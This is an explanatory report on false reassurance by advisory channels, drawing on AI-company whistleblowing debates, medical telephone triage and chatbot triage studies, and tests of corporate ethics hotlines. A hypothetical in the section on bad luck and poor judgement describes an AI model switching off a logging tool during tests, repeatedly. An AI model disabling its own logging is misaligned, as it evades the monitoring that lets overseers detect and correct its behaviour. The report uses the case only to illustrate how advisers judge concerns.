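# False reassurance from channels that advise people on safety concerns

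## What is false reassurance, and why does it matter for advisory channels?

False reassurance is the error of telling someone with a valid concern that there is no need to act. A concern is valid if a full and informed review would find that it needs action. A nurse on a medical phone line, the staff of a company ethics helpline, and a knowledgeable friend can all make this error. Each is an advisory channel, which is a person or service that someone can ask whether a concern is serious, before or instead of making a formal report. The asker is the person who raises the concern, and the adviser is the person or system that answers.

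Companies that develop artificial intelligence are a recent setting for the problem. William Saunders was a research engineer at OpenAI from 2021 until February 2024 (Center for Humane Technology, *Former OpenAI Engineer William Saunders on Silence*, 2024). He worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Saunders wanted people in his position to be able to get feedback from neutral experts before making any high-stakes report. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, he argued that corporate leaders have an incentive to minimise problems, so someone without a conflict of interest should evaluate employees' concerns. On 17 September 2024, he also asked a US Senate subcommittee for "a clear point of contact" (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024).

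In *Why We Need an AI Safety Hotline* (MIT Technology Review, 2024), the law professor Kevin Frazier proposed a hotline on which volunteers would advise AI workers about their concerns. Ideally, a caller would learn that the risk is not severe. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that runs the Third Opinion consultation service for AI staff, likewise hopes that experts' answers will put the asker's mind at rest. A reassuring answer benefits everyone if it is right, but does harm if it is wrong.

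Frazier's preference makes sense given what employees can lose by reporting. Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Alarm can also cause problems for companies. TIME reported one OpenAI employee's argument that colleagues who go public with safety fears make it harder for laboratories to deal with highly sensitive issues. An adviser who correctly tells an asker not to worry spares both the employee and the company these problems.

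A mistaken reassurance is harder to notice than a mistaken warning. A mistaken warning tends to come to light because the asker files a report and an investigation finds nothing. After a mistaken reassurance, the asker goes back to work and nobody looks further. In an AI company, there may be no one else to raise the concern. In a June 2024 open letter, which Saunders appended to his testimony, Saunders, Kokotajlo and eleven other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said of AI companies that employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". AIWI has collected 6 cases from named insiders and 16 anonymous reports from AI and large technology companies. It credits one insider's testimony with shaping the European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act, and another's reports to regulators with contributing to a recall of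 2 million vehicles. These insiders did speak up, and the results were unusually large, so their cases suggest the most that a dropped concern might be worth, not the average.

### The error measures

In a simple model, a concern is either valid or not, and the answer either reassures the asker or tells them to act, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Adviser sees no need to act | Adviser tells the asker to act |
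|---|---|---|
| **Concern is valid** | False reassurance | Correct warning |
| **Concern is not valid** | Correct reassurance | False alarm |

The *miss rate* is the share of valid concerns that receive false reassurance, or one minus what statisticians call sensitivity. The *false omission rate* is the share of reassuring answers that are wrong. The *base rate* is the share of all concerns brought to a channel that are valid.

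The miss rate and the false omission rate both have the number of false reassurances as their numerator, but their denominators differ. A person who has just been told not to worry needs the false omission rate, while someone deciding whether a company can rely on the channel to catch its problems needs the miss rate. The two rates can differ greatly when valid concerns are rare.

Some answers don't fit neatly into the table's columns. An adviser may say that something is probably fine but worth watching, or may decline to judge. Anyone who measures a channel has to decide beforehand which column these answers belong in, and that decision can change the miss rate considerably.

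### Ignored reports, retaliation and bad luck

Public argument about AI insiders has mostly concerned failures other than false reassurance. In one such failure, somebody with the power to act receives a warning and does nothing. That is a failure of reporting channels, which exist to carry information to people who can use it. The anonymous "integrity hotline" that OpenAI mentioned in a June 2024 statement, covered by Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), is a reporting channel. So is FLARE-AI, which Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) to route a single report of an AI flaw to every organisation that needs to see it.

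A person whose report goes unanswered still has the concern and can take it elsewhere. Saunders gives the example of an imaginary employee, Eve, who waits out the 30 days her company allows itself to reply, hears nothing, and then talks to a reporter. Deadlines and rights of appeal are good remedies for silence, but they do little for someone who has been falsely reassured, because that person is no longer waiting for an answer.

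In practice, one office may both take reports and give advice. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), staff who are unsure whether behaviour amounts to misconduct should report it anyway. Some hotline reports will therefore also be questions, and a reply that nothing is wrong will reassure the person who asked.

Retaliation is adverse action against people for raising a concern, or to discourage them from raising one. Whether OpenAI has retaliated against staff is disputed. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and that it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. By October, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) was citing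 further firings at OpenAI as evidence against self-regulation by AI companies.

It is hard to tell from the available figures how much risk an insider runs. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which people who had reported internally made up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. This doesn't show that reporting internally is more dangerous than reporting externally, because if nearly everyone reports internally first, nearly all retaliation cases will involve people who did so.

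California's SB 53 forbids retaliation against people who disclose "critical risks" from the most advanced AI systems, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. But a ban on retaliation does not prevent wrong advice, which can come even from an adviser who is kind, discreet and independent of the company. Fear of retaliation probably sends more people to advisory channels, and it gives them a reason to hope for a reassuring answer.

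False reassurance is harder to separate from poor judgement. A reassurance is false if the concern was more serious than the adviser said, even if the adviser judged it well from what they knew or could have found out. For example, an engineer might ask whether it matters that a model switched off a logging tool during a test, without mentioning that the same thing happened in forty other tests. If the adviser asked about repeats and the engineer, under a confidentiality agreement, would discuss only the one test, calling the incident minor may have been the most reasonable answer available. If the adviser never asked, the same answer was a poor judgement.

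The distinction can be put more exactly. Let *p* be the probability that the concern is valid, as a competent adviser would estimate it from the facts to hand and from any that a few sensible questions would have brought out. Let *M* be the harm of a false reassurance and *F* the harm of a false alarm, and assume that correct answers cost nothing. Reassuring the asker then has an expected cost of *pM*, and telling the asker to act has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*. Reassurance is the better choice only when

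*p* < *F* / (*F* + *M*).

A mistaken reassurance is bad luck if the chance of a problem was below that line, but reassuring someone when the chance is above it is poor judgment, however confident the adviser felt. Where *M* is far larger than *F*, as with a heart attack or a catastrophic failure of an AI system, the line is close to zero, so "probably fine" is not a good enough reason to reassure anyone.

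The miss rate should include both unlucky answers and poor ones, since the valid concern goes no further in either case. Training and better questions reduce poor judgements, but unlucky answers will continue until advisers have more of the facts.

Judging reassurance by its outcome can mislead in both directions. If a full review of everything anyone could have known at the time would have dismissed the concern, then the concern was not valid and the reassurance was correct, even if things turned out badly. An adviser who dismisses a real chance of disaster has given false reassurance even if the disaster never comes.

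### Deciding which concerns were valid

All of these measures depend on knowing which concerns were valid. Researchers determine this with a reference standard, which is the best available way of finding out the truth independently of the answer being tested. Heart attacks have a good reference standard. A hospital can record an electrocardiogram and test the blood for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Within hours, doctors who know nothing about the earlier phone call can usually tell whether the caller was having a heart attack.

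Some concerns about AI come close to this. Saunders told the Senate that for long periods OpenAI had vulnerabilities that would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. A security team can check a claim like that by attempting the theft. The AI safety concerns that OpenAI staff may raise also include noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A reviewer of that kind of concern at least has a written rule to compare with the facts.

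The same list includes "insufficient mitigations" for known risks, and emerging risks from new capabilities. Whether mitigations are sufficient is a matter of judgement, and often no law settles it. The signatories of the 2024 letter complained that many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. A reviewer also can't rely on waiting to see whether harm occurs, because it may be years away, or it may be an unlikely catastrophe whose absence proves little. If the company acts on the concern, nobody learns what would have happened otherwise. Even experts who agree on every fact can differ over how much risk is tolerable, and OpenAI warns its staff that AI safety concerns "can be subject to good faith disagreements".

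A concern can also be too general to check. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could end humanity. A commentator in Fortune (2026) objected that the warning was vague, lacked proof and did not identify a project that anyone could shut down. Those are fair complaints about a call to action, but they do not make the warning wrong. A reviewer would struggle to place it in either row of the table.

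The practical substitute for the truth is the verdict of a panel of experts who have all the facts and judge the concern without knowing what the adviser answered. The less the experts agree, the less reliable their verdict is, and if they split evenly, an apparent miss may only be a difference of opinion.

When OpenAI staff escalate an AI safety concern, the compliance team and subject experts try to determine whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation. The review can end with everyone satisfied with the process but no finding on whether the concern was correct.

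### Why the evidence comes from elsewhere

No channel that advises AI company staff appears to have a published miss rate, partly because there is no reference standard and partly because of secrecy. In January 2026 AIWI rated OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among the leading AI companies, but found nothing in it about monitoring the system or measuring its performance. xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their policies.

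Medicine and corporate compliance have more data. Some callers to medical phone lines are later hospitalised, so researchers can look for under-triage, which is judging a case less urgent than it is. Companies with ethics hotlines can calculate a substantiation rate, the share of closed reports that the organisation's own investigation upheld. This rate is a weaker guide to false reassurance because it leaves out anyone an adviser talked out of reporting.

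The percentages from these fields should not carry over to AI companies, because a telephone nurse hears about chest pain all the time, while an AI expert may meet a particular worry once in a career. The kinds of mistakes advisers make are more likely to carry over, since both the nurse and the AI expert work from one person's partial account and often never learn how the case ended.

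## How often do medical advice lines miss serious cases?

Telephone triage sorts callers by how urgently they need care. The caller describes the symptoms, a nurse or call handler asks scripted questions, and the call ends with an urgency level and a matching course of action, such as an ambulance, an appointment within a day or rest at home. Under Belgium's 1733 guideline, for example, the operator picks one of 40 protocols based on the main complaint. Each protocol lists six urgency levels, and the operator checks for the danger signs of the highest level first, then works down.

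England's NHS 111 line assesses many callers twice (Sexton et al., 2025). Call handlers without medical training do the first assessment, guided by software. They send about 24% of callers straight to emergency care, direct 8% to a service such as a general practice or pharmacy, and advise 15% to look after themselves. They refer about half to another provider, where a clinician, usually a nurse, typically calls back and reassesses the case.

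Under-triage is a broader error than false reassurance. A nurse who tells a caller having a heart attack to see a family doctor tomorrow has under-triaged the case, but has still told the caller to act. Most triage studies count both kinds of error together, so their miss rates are higher than the share of serious cases in which the adviser saw no need for action.

### Three safety figures from one review

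In *Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care* (2011), Huibers, Smits and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of calls made outside surgery hours. They counted an answer as unsafe if it could harm the caller by underrating the urgency or sending them to too low a level of care. Some studies used simulated patients, people who phone a service with a scripted illness to see how it responds.

| Callers | Evidence | Safe answers, on average |
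|---|---|---|
| All real callers | 10 studies, 4,934 calls | 97% |
| Real callers with highly urgent problems | 5 studies, 1,266 calls | 89% |
| Simulated patients with highly urgent problems | 10 studies | 46% |

The 97% figure covers all callers. Most people who ring an advice line aren't seriously ill, so advisers have few chances to make a dangerous mistake. The miss rate covers only serious cases, so it has to come from the other two rows, which imply rates of 11% and 54%.

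Rarity can't explain the gap between those two, because both concern urgent cases. Huibers and colleagues attribute part of it to how researchers judge the answers. The designers of a simulated case fix the right answer in advance, so any departure from it is easy to see. Experts often review answers to real calls afterwards, when several decisions may look defensible and an illness that sounded urgent may have turned out milder. The simulated cases may also be harder than ordinary ones.

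Huibers and colleagues suggest that studies of real patients are the most valid, since simulated patients present only a few, possibly complex, problems. That seems right for estimating how a line performs on an ordinary day. But the 11% could be too low, because a reviewer who works from records sees only what the adviser wrote down. If a nurse never asked about chest pain, the record may not mention it. Two studies partly avoided this problem by starting from patients with a proven acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. Advisers mishandled 13% of these cases in one study and 21% in the other.

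The 54% is an average across studies in which simulated patients received safe answers anywhere from 9% to 100% of the time. This average is better evidence that advice lines can fail badly on some dangerous cases than of how often they fail in general.

A small Belgian test produced a similar result. In *Performance of a new guideline for telephone triage in out-of-hours services* (Morreel, Philips and colleagues, 2020), family doctors acted out ten invented cases for 12 operators using the 1733 guideline. Only two of the cases, a man with severe abdominal pain and a baby with heat stroke, were potentially life-threatening. The operators recognised this in 10 of the 24 calls about these cases, a sensitivity of 42%. They rated less serious cases as life-threatening in only 8 of 95 calls.

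Those operators knew they were taking part in a test, which should have made them more careful, but they had received only half a day's training on a new guideline. Across all ten cases they chose the correct urgency level 35% of the time, yet they rated their confidence in that choice at 7.5 out of 10 on average. One operator underestimated none of the cases and two underestimated four, though some of that spread will be luck because each operator handled so few calls.

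### Clinicians and call handlers in England

A much larger study allows a comparison between clinicians and people without medical training. Sexton's team studied 98,946 calls made to NHS 111 between April 2019 and October 2020 that had gone through both rounds of triage. They linked each call to hospital records for the 24 hours after the clinician's decision. About 21% of the patients went to an emergency department, were admitted to hospital, or both.

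Among patients whom a hospital later admitted, call handlers missed 5.9% and clinicians missed 18.5%, where a miss means the patient was not assigned care within six hours. Clinicians had higher specificity, meaning that they correctly rated more of the people without the outcome as less urgent. Among patients who did not go to an emergency department, clinicians rated 97.7% as able to wait more than an hour, compared with 65.4% for call handlers.

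Sexton's team describe the call handlers as risk-averse. They sent so many people onwards that only 21% of those they rated as needing care within two hours went to an emergency department, compared with 46% for the clinicians. A service staffed only by call handlers would therefore overwhelm hospitals and urgent care providers. Using clinicians reduces that demand, but they place a larger share of serious cases in a lower category.

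However, the call handlers' record looks better than it should, because the study includes only calls that they passed on to a clinician and leaves out callers they told to stay at home. Earlier research by Lewis and colleagues, which Sexton's team cite, covers some of those callers. Of the adults whom NHS 111 advised to look after themselves, 11% went to an emergency department within 48 hours, and staff there judged that 88% of them had urgent needs. If every visit was about the problem that prompted the call, the false omission rate would be about 10%.

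The English data also allow an estimate of outright false reassurance. Emergency departments classed about 3,000 of the patients as needing very urgent care or immediate resuscitation. Clinicians had given 16% of these patients an urgency level lower than "within 6 hours". They had placed 202, or about 7% of the 3,000, in the lowest category, which covers self-care and advice to contact a different service. So fewer than half of the under-triaged patients in this group had been told something close to "don't worry".

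Hospital use is an imperfect reference standard. Some patients got worse after the call, and others went to hospital for an unrelated problem. Of the under-triaged patients whom a hospital admitted, 63% went home within a day, and a few of those had come for planned treatment. These cases make the clinicians look worse than they were. Patients also act on the advice they hear, which makes the clinicians look better than they were. A patient who goes to hospital on a clinician's advice counts as a correct warning, but one who is told to stay at home and suffers there does not count as a miss.

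The most striking differences were between providers. The three in the study had a similar mix of staff and used the same software for the second round. Sexton's team found that the odds of potential under-triage were 5.6 times as high at one provider as at another, after adjusting for the patient's age, sex, symptoms and neighbourhood, and for the time and length of the call. For this figure, they counted a case as potential under-triage if a hospital admitted the patient after a clinician had rated the problem as less urgent than "within 6 hours". When they used the emergency department's urgency rating instead of admission, the ratio was 7.1.

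Rates of under-triage varied still more between individual clinicians. Leaving out the most extreme 5% of clinicians, the odds of under-triage at the top of the range were about 16 times those at the bottom. No symptom or age group made nearly as large a difference. Clinicians who had handled more calls did not clearly do better, and the point estimates for those who had handled the most calls were worse. Calls shorter than five minutes had 1.7 times the odds of under-triage of calls lasting 10 to 15 minutes, perhaps because the clinician had left some of the software's questions unanswered. Calls between midnight and six in the morning had a similar increase in risk.

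This variation is probably the English evidence most relevant to AI companies. Nurses who used the same script and each answered hundreds of calls still differed widely in how many serious cases they missed. Experts who advise AI staff are unlikely to have a tested script, so there is little reason to expect them to be more consistent. An employee's risk of false reassurance may therefore depend heavily on which expert answers.

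### Reviews that found no difference in safety

Other reviews are more comforting. *The quality, safety and governance of telephone triage and advice services* (Lake, Georgiou and colleagues, 2017) reviewed ten systematic reviews and concluded that measures of safety tended to show "no major difference" between telephone services and traditional care. But only two of the ten had examined safety specifically. One was the review by Huibers and colleagues, which reported the 46% figure for simulated patients. The other used patient surveys and medical records and concluded that telephone triage was reasonably safe.

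Comparing advice lines with traditional care does not show how often the lines miss serious illnesses. If telephone nurses and family doctors miss the same share of serious illnesses, a study will find no difference between the two groups, however large that share is.

Differences in rare outcomes are also hard to detect in trials. Lake and colleagues included a review that described a randomised trial in which nurses and doctors handled calls. The trial found no difference in deaths over the next seven days. Deaths after such calls are uncommon. In one trial that Huibers and colleagues cite, 0.8% of the control patients died. Researchers would need about 35,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.8% to 1%. Huibers and colleagues warned that studies of harm were often too small to find differences in clinical outcomes, so a finding of "no difference" may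 only mean that the sample was too small.

In *Service use, clinical outcomes and user experience associated with urgent care services* (2022), Sexton, Dale and colleagues reviewed 31 studies of software-supported telephone triage and also found very limited evidence on clinical outcomes. Four studies had data on hospital admissions that pointed to possible under-triage, but none had set out to measure it. In one of them, hospitals admitted 38% of emergency patients whom the line had directed to immediate or prompt care, and 37% of those it had directed to non-urgent care. People who go to hospital after hearing that their problem isn't urgent are probably sicker than those who accept the advice, so the second group is not a fair sample of reassured callers, and the similar rates don't show that the advice was worthless.

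In another of the four studies, a hospital admitted 71 children after a call, and 34 of them had received advice less urgent than going to an emergency department. This again shows that advice lines miss some serious cases, but not how many callers were seriously ill in total.

### AI chatbots as triage advisers

Chatbots have become another medical advice line. More than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT for health advice by January 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). Chatbots are easier to study than nurses in one respect, because a researcher can give a chatbot the same case many times and change a single remark.

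In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the triage advice of ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service that OpenAI launched that January. They wrote 30 cases in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added test or examination results. They then varied the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether the patient mentioned someone else's opinion of the symptoms, which produced 960 answers in total. Each answer had to be one of four recommendations: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

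ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 answers about clear emergencies (52%). All 33 advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. That delay could be deadly, but the patient was still told to seek care. The system also advised seeing a doctor, mostly for a routine appointment, for 65% of patients who could safely have stayed at home.

The 52% figure comes from only two illnesses: a worsening asthma attack, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. The researchers found no under-triage in a further 128 answers about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. The errors occurred in cases where the danger was in how the illness might develop. In one asthma answer, the chatbot mentioned a slightly raised carbon dioxide level, an early sign of failing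 breathing, but discounted it partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

Other people's opinions had some influence on the advice in borderline cases, where doctors considered two neighbouring levels acceptable. The advice changed in 13% of answers with a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious" and 3% of those without one. Nearly all the changed answers stayed within what the doctors accepted, and the remarks had no significant effect in clear-cut cases. Some of the remarks were alarming rather than reassuring, and only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care. The trial therefore doesn't support one co-author's claim to Fox News that the system became "nearly 12 times more likely to downplay" symptoms after a relative played them down. The figure of 12 is an odds ratio for a change in either direction.

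OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower disputed the test's design, telling Healthcare Brew (2026) that it did not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT usually go. Independent researchers found some support for that objection. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same cases to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They kept the medical facts the same but changed how the patient worded the question and how the model had to answer. On the four descriptions of emergencies behind the 52%, under-triage varied threefold.

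| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, under the original test's instructions | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |

Every free-text answer counted as a miss in the third row recommended that the patient be seen the same day. The scale had no level for that, so the scorers filed these answers under "24 to 48 hours". Many of them also named a blood reading or symptom that should send the patient to hospital at once. The original researchers judged that the asthma case had to go straight to an emergency department, but a doctor who checked a sample of the answers disagreed.

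Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so they cannot say what it would have advised in an ordinary conversation. Free text did not always lower the score. In a separate experiment with a differently written asthma case, three of the models chose the emergency level in every trial when they could write freely, but in only 0% to 24% of trials when they had to pick a letter. A channel's miss rate therefore means little unless the researchers explain how they treated conditional answers.

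Later models did well on a narrower test. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) gave six chatbots 50 invented urological cases in August 2026, half of them emergencies. The chatbots gave free-text answers in Chinese, which specialists sorted into three levels of urgency. Depending on the model, the chatbots caught 93% to 100% of emergencies, and four of the six missed none. Each also recognised at least 96% of the non-emergencies, so they did not catch emergencies by sending everyone to hospital. In some cases, the patient or a relative played down the symptoms, but Cai and colleagues did not report those results separately. They also judged 3% of all answers dangerous, so a chatbot that gets the urgency right may still give harmful advice about what to do in the meantime.

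Results for AI triage tools in primary care are more mixed. In the studies covered by *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (2026), under-triage ranged from 2% to 17%, and none reported a serious injury or death due to the tool. The 2% figure may be lower because it counted only potentially harmful errors. In a much smaller comparison, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (2025), ChatGPT and Google's Gemini recognised all five emergencies. NHS 111 online missed one, a sudden rise in pressure inside the eye, but advised a call with a nurse, who might still have caught the problem.

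All these written cases give the chatbot an orderly account of the illness. People with a real worry may leave out an important detail, and they may not follow good advice. In the randomised trial *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, participants recognised 68% of emergencies before consulting ChatGPT and 91% afterwards, but the trial included too few emergencies to rule out chance. ChatGPT also made participants worse at recognising problems they could safely treat at home.

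*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read about an illness and decided what to do, using either a chatbot or whatever they would normally use. When the researchers gave the chatbots the full description directly, the chatbots gave the right course of action 56% of the time on average. Participants who consulted the same chatbots were right less than 45% of the time, no better than those without one. Both groups tended to underestimate the urgency.

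The chatbots in that trial, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are well behind current ones, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the way the conversations went wrong may be more lasting. Bean and colleagues read a sample of 30 conversations and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important information. The participant added further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Small differences in wording could also matter a great deal. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of bleeding around the brain, but one received advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

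## What do company ethics hotlines tell people who ask for guidance?

In 2017 Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, tested the ethics hotlines of large American companies by sending them four scripted messages. Each message described a troubling situation at work and asked for guidance, and was worded the same way for every company that received it. *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018), a draft that Soltes circulated, reports the companies' answers. The final version is *Paper Versus Practice* (2020).

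Company ethics hotlines mostly take allegations, but they are supposed to give advice too. US sentencing guidelines call for a system through which staff can "report or seek guidance". A company that has such a system as part of an effective compliance programme can have a criminal fine cut by up to 95%. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also requires listed companies to accept anonymous complaints about accounting. These rules give companies strong reasons to set up a hotline, but less reason to make sure that it gives good answers, because regulators have rarely checked.

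### The same question to many companies

Soltes randomly selected 250 companies from 685 in the S&P 500 and S&P 400 midcap indices. Compliance officers from outside the sample read early versions of the messages and found them too precise, so Soltes rewrote them in the casual style of real hotline reports. Harvard's lawyers worried about liability for false statements, so Soltes described conduct that might become wrong, depending on what happened next, and gave the companies too little detail to start a costly investigation.

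Soltes had also planned to phone the hotlines, but in a pilot, the message that reached the company depended heavily on who wrote it down. The main study therefore used only web forms and e-mail, and each message reached between 152 and 164 companies. People who phone a hotline may still have their message recorded poorly, so the answers real users get may vary more than the ones Soltes received.

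| Subject of the message | Companies reached | Gave no answer | Average days to first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A council member wants to use the company's parking lot | 152 | 9.9% | 5.1 |
| A supervisor suggests holding back invoices | 161 | 7.5% | 4.1 |
| A colleague appears in a photograph of a neo-Nazi rally | 164 | 11.6% | 4.2 |
| Managers give client accounts to staff who drink with the client | 161 | 11.2% | 5.3 |

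Companies answered about 90% of the 638 messages within two weeks. In the remaining cases, the company either closed the case without writing anything or had not replied by then. In 2018 Soltes concluded that complaints that companies routinely ignore their hotlines were overstated. That seems fair for messages that arrive, but many people may never get a message through. Soltes also tried the companies' phone numbers and web links, and found at least one obstacle to reporting at 49 of the 250 companies (20%). Another 19 had hotlines that an outsider could not test.

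The most common obstacle was a link to the general website of a hotline supplier, whose staff told callers to ask their employer for the right address. Some web forms required details, such as a location, but did not list the correct options for that company. Two phone lines were dead. At one company, the employee who answered the phone said it was the wrong number, then used caller ID to ring back and offer to take an anonymous report. These obstacles mean that some people with a question will take it to a colleague or a manager instead, or give up, though none of them amounts to false reassurance.

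Even a good answer can come too late. In one case, the person asking about the parking lot request wanted to know before going ahead, but the company took three weeks to warn that it was "definitely a conflict of interest issue".

### The council member's request

In the parking lot message, a local council member wants to use one of the company's lots for an event at their child's school. The council makes zoning decisions that affect the company, and the asker expects the favour to help the company later. A colleague has pointed out that it could look suspicious and suggested getting someone else at the school to make the request "officially".

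Most companies asked for more information, such as the name of the council member or the location of the school. But 46 gave a definite answer on the facts they had. About 24 of these (52%) approved the request and about 22 (47%) refused it. ProMarket, a University of Chicago blog, reported that 52% of the companies that received the message had approved. The correct share is about 16%, because most companies had not given a definite answer.

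One company that approved lending the parking lot called it a way to be "a good steward to the community". Another reasoned that no single council member could decide a zoning case, and that this one could abstain if the company ever needed a vote. A company that refused said its lobbying policy and its Foreign Corrupt Practices Act policy both prohibited the favour. That law covers bribes to foreign officials, but the message was about an American official, so even a cautious answer may rest on doubtful reasoning.

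Designers of simulated patient studies fix a correct answer in advance, but Soltes did not, so the study measures how far advisers agree and cannot be used to calculate a miss rate. If the same answer is right for every company, at least 22 of the 46 gave the wrong one. If the only defensible reply was to ask for more facts, all 46 answered too soon, although only the 24 approvals could be false reassurance. But the right answer may differ between companies, since one may ban all favours to officials while another allows some support for local schools.

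There is still a good case that the approvals were too hasty. The person who asked for the favour openly linked it to future zoning decisions, and the colleague suggested hiding who had asked. Neither of the two approving answers that Soltes quotes mentions this suggestion. A short delay would have done the company little harm, so the adviser could easily have asked a few questions first.

The 46 companies are also unrepresentative of hotlines in general, because they were the most willing to give a verdict based on a single message. The more careful majority might have agreed with one another once they had the facts, but some of them might also have approved the request. Soltes never answered their questions, partly because inventing details would have added to the legal risk, so nobody knows how those cases would have ended.

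Soltes looked for features of the companies that predicted their answers and found few. Companies with traits associated with weak financial controls were more likely to approve the parking lot request, but the evidence was weak because there were only 46 answers. Soltes suspects that the people who handle the messages, or the procedures they follow, matter more than the type of company. That would fit the wide variation between clinicians at NHS 111. An AI company's general reputation may likewise be a poor guide to the advice a particular employee will get.

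### The withheld invoices

The invoice message came from someone whose team had been too busy to open and pay all of the previous quarter's invoices on time, so the late payments were coming out of the current quarter's budget. A supervisor had suggested holding back a similar amount to compensate, and the sender asked whether to do so.

Soltes deliberately left out the most important fact, which is whether the accountants had already recorded the costs. Companies normally *accrue* expenses, meaning that they record a cost when they incur it, even if they pay later. If the accountants had done so here, holding back the invoices would only delay payment. If they had not, the company would understate its costs for the quarter and might publish a false profit.

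Nearly all the companies asked for more details, but their comments gave very different impressions. One warned of "a form of financial fraud" if staff had not entered the invoices in the accounts on time, while another saw "nothing wrong with this practice" if staff had accrued them. Both companies could have been applying the same accounting rule.

The answers would still sound like opposites to an asker who doesn't know how the accountants treated the invoices. The message said the team had not opened some of the invoices until the new quarter. Nobody can enter an unopened invoice in the accounts, although the company may have accrued the cost from other records. An adviser who noticed this detail would have had reason to ask before calling the practice harmless.

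Other answers were harder to reconcile. One company told the asker that it was "absolutely not okay" to delay payment, with no exception for costs the accountants had already recorded. Two companies sent the asker to human resources, one of them mainly in case the asker was uncomfortable with the supervisor's instructions. Soltes points out that most hotline reports concern personnel matters, so an office used to these may mistake an accounting problem for a dispute with a manager. Other companies consulted senior finance staff, and one brought in outside forensic experts.

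Questions about AI systems can depend on a missing fact in the same way. Suppose an engineer asks whether it matters that a model failed a safety test shortly before its release. If the people who approved the release knew about the failure, it may be an ordinary risk that they chose to accept, but if nobody told them, it could be serious. The engineer may not know whether they were told, and an adviser from outside the company would have even more trouble finding out.

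Some answers about invoices carried the name of the person who wrote them, and others came from an unnamed office. Soltes estimated an 18% chance that a signed answer would call the matter serious, compared with 4% for an unsigned one. Soltes did not assign the signatures at random, so they may not have caused the difference. Companies that let staff sign their answers may have more careful advisers, or senior staff may both sign more often and take accounting questions more seriously.

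The figures also do not match. The calculation covers 187 companies, but only 161 are listed as having received the invoice message. If the other 26 were counted as unsigned answers that did not call the matter serious, the 4% is too low. It is too early to conclude that an AI company could make its advisers more cautious by having them sign their names.

### When the company asks for more information

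Asking for more facts is often the best reply, but it helps only if the person comes back. The *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* from NAVEX, a company that sells hotline software and services, covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. In the median organisation, people who reported anonymously returned to the system at least once in only 31% of cases, the highest figure in five years.

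An anonymous reporter who never returns to the hotline will not see the company's questions. Most companies in Soltes's study replied with questions, so they would often have ended up giving no advice. Some reporters may not return because their first message was complete, in which case the 31% return rate makes the problem look worse than it is. People who ask for guidance also have more reason to come back than people who only want to pass on information, so their return rate may be higher.

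Some companies deal with the problem by discouraging anonymity. Soltes found that 33 of the 250 companies (13%) did so in their codes of conduct, and some explained that anonymous reports are hard to investigate. Companies with more recent regulatory violations were more likely to do this. An adviser needs to be able to reach the person asking, but the policy may deter people who fear retaliation, including some with the most serious concerns.

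### What substantiation rates leave out

Companies usually judge their hotlines by the substantiation rate. NAVEX defines this as the share of allegations that an organisation upheld, wholly or partly, out of all those it either upheld or rejected. The median rate across organisations was 44% in 2025, down from a record 46% the year before. NAVEX generally treats a higher rate as a good sign, because it suggests that staff know what to report and that investigators can establish the facts.

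The formula leaves out two relevant groups. One is the 8% of contacts that organisations record as inquiries rather than allegations. All four of Soltes's messages asked for guidance, so if an organisation filed them as inquiries, its answers would not affect the rate, however bad they were. The other is allegations that organisations close for lack of information. If an anonymous reporter never sees the company's follow-up question, the company may close the case and leave it out of the rate.

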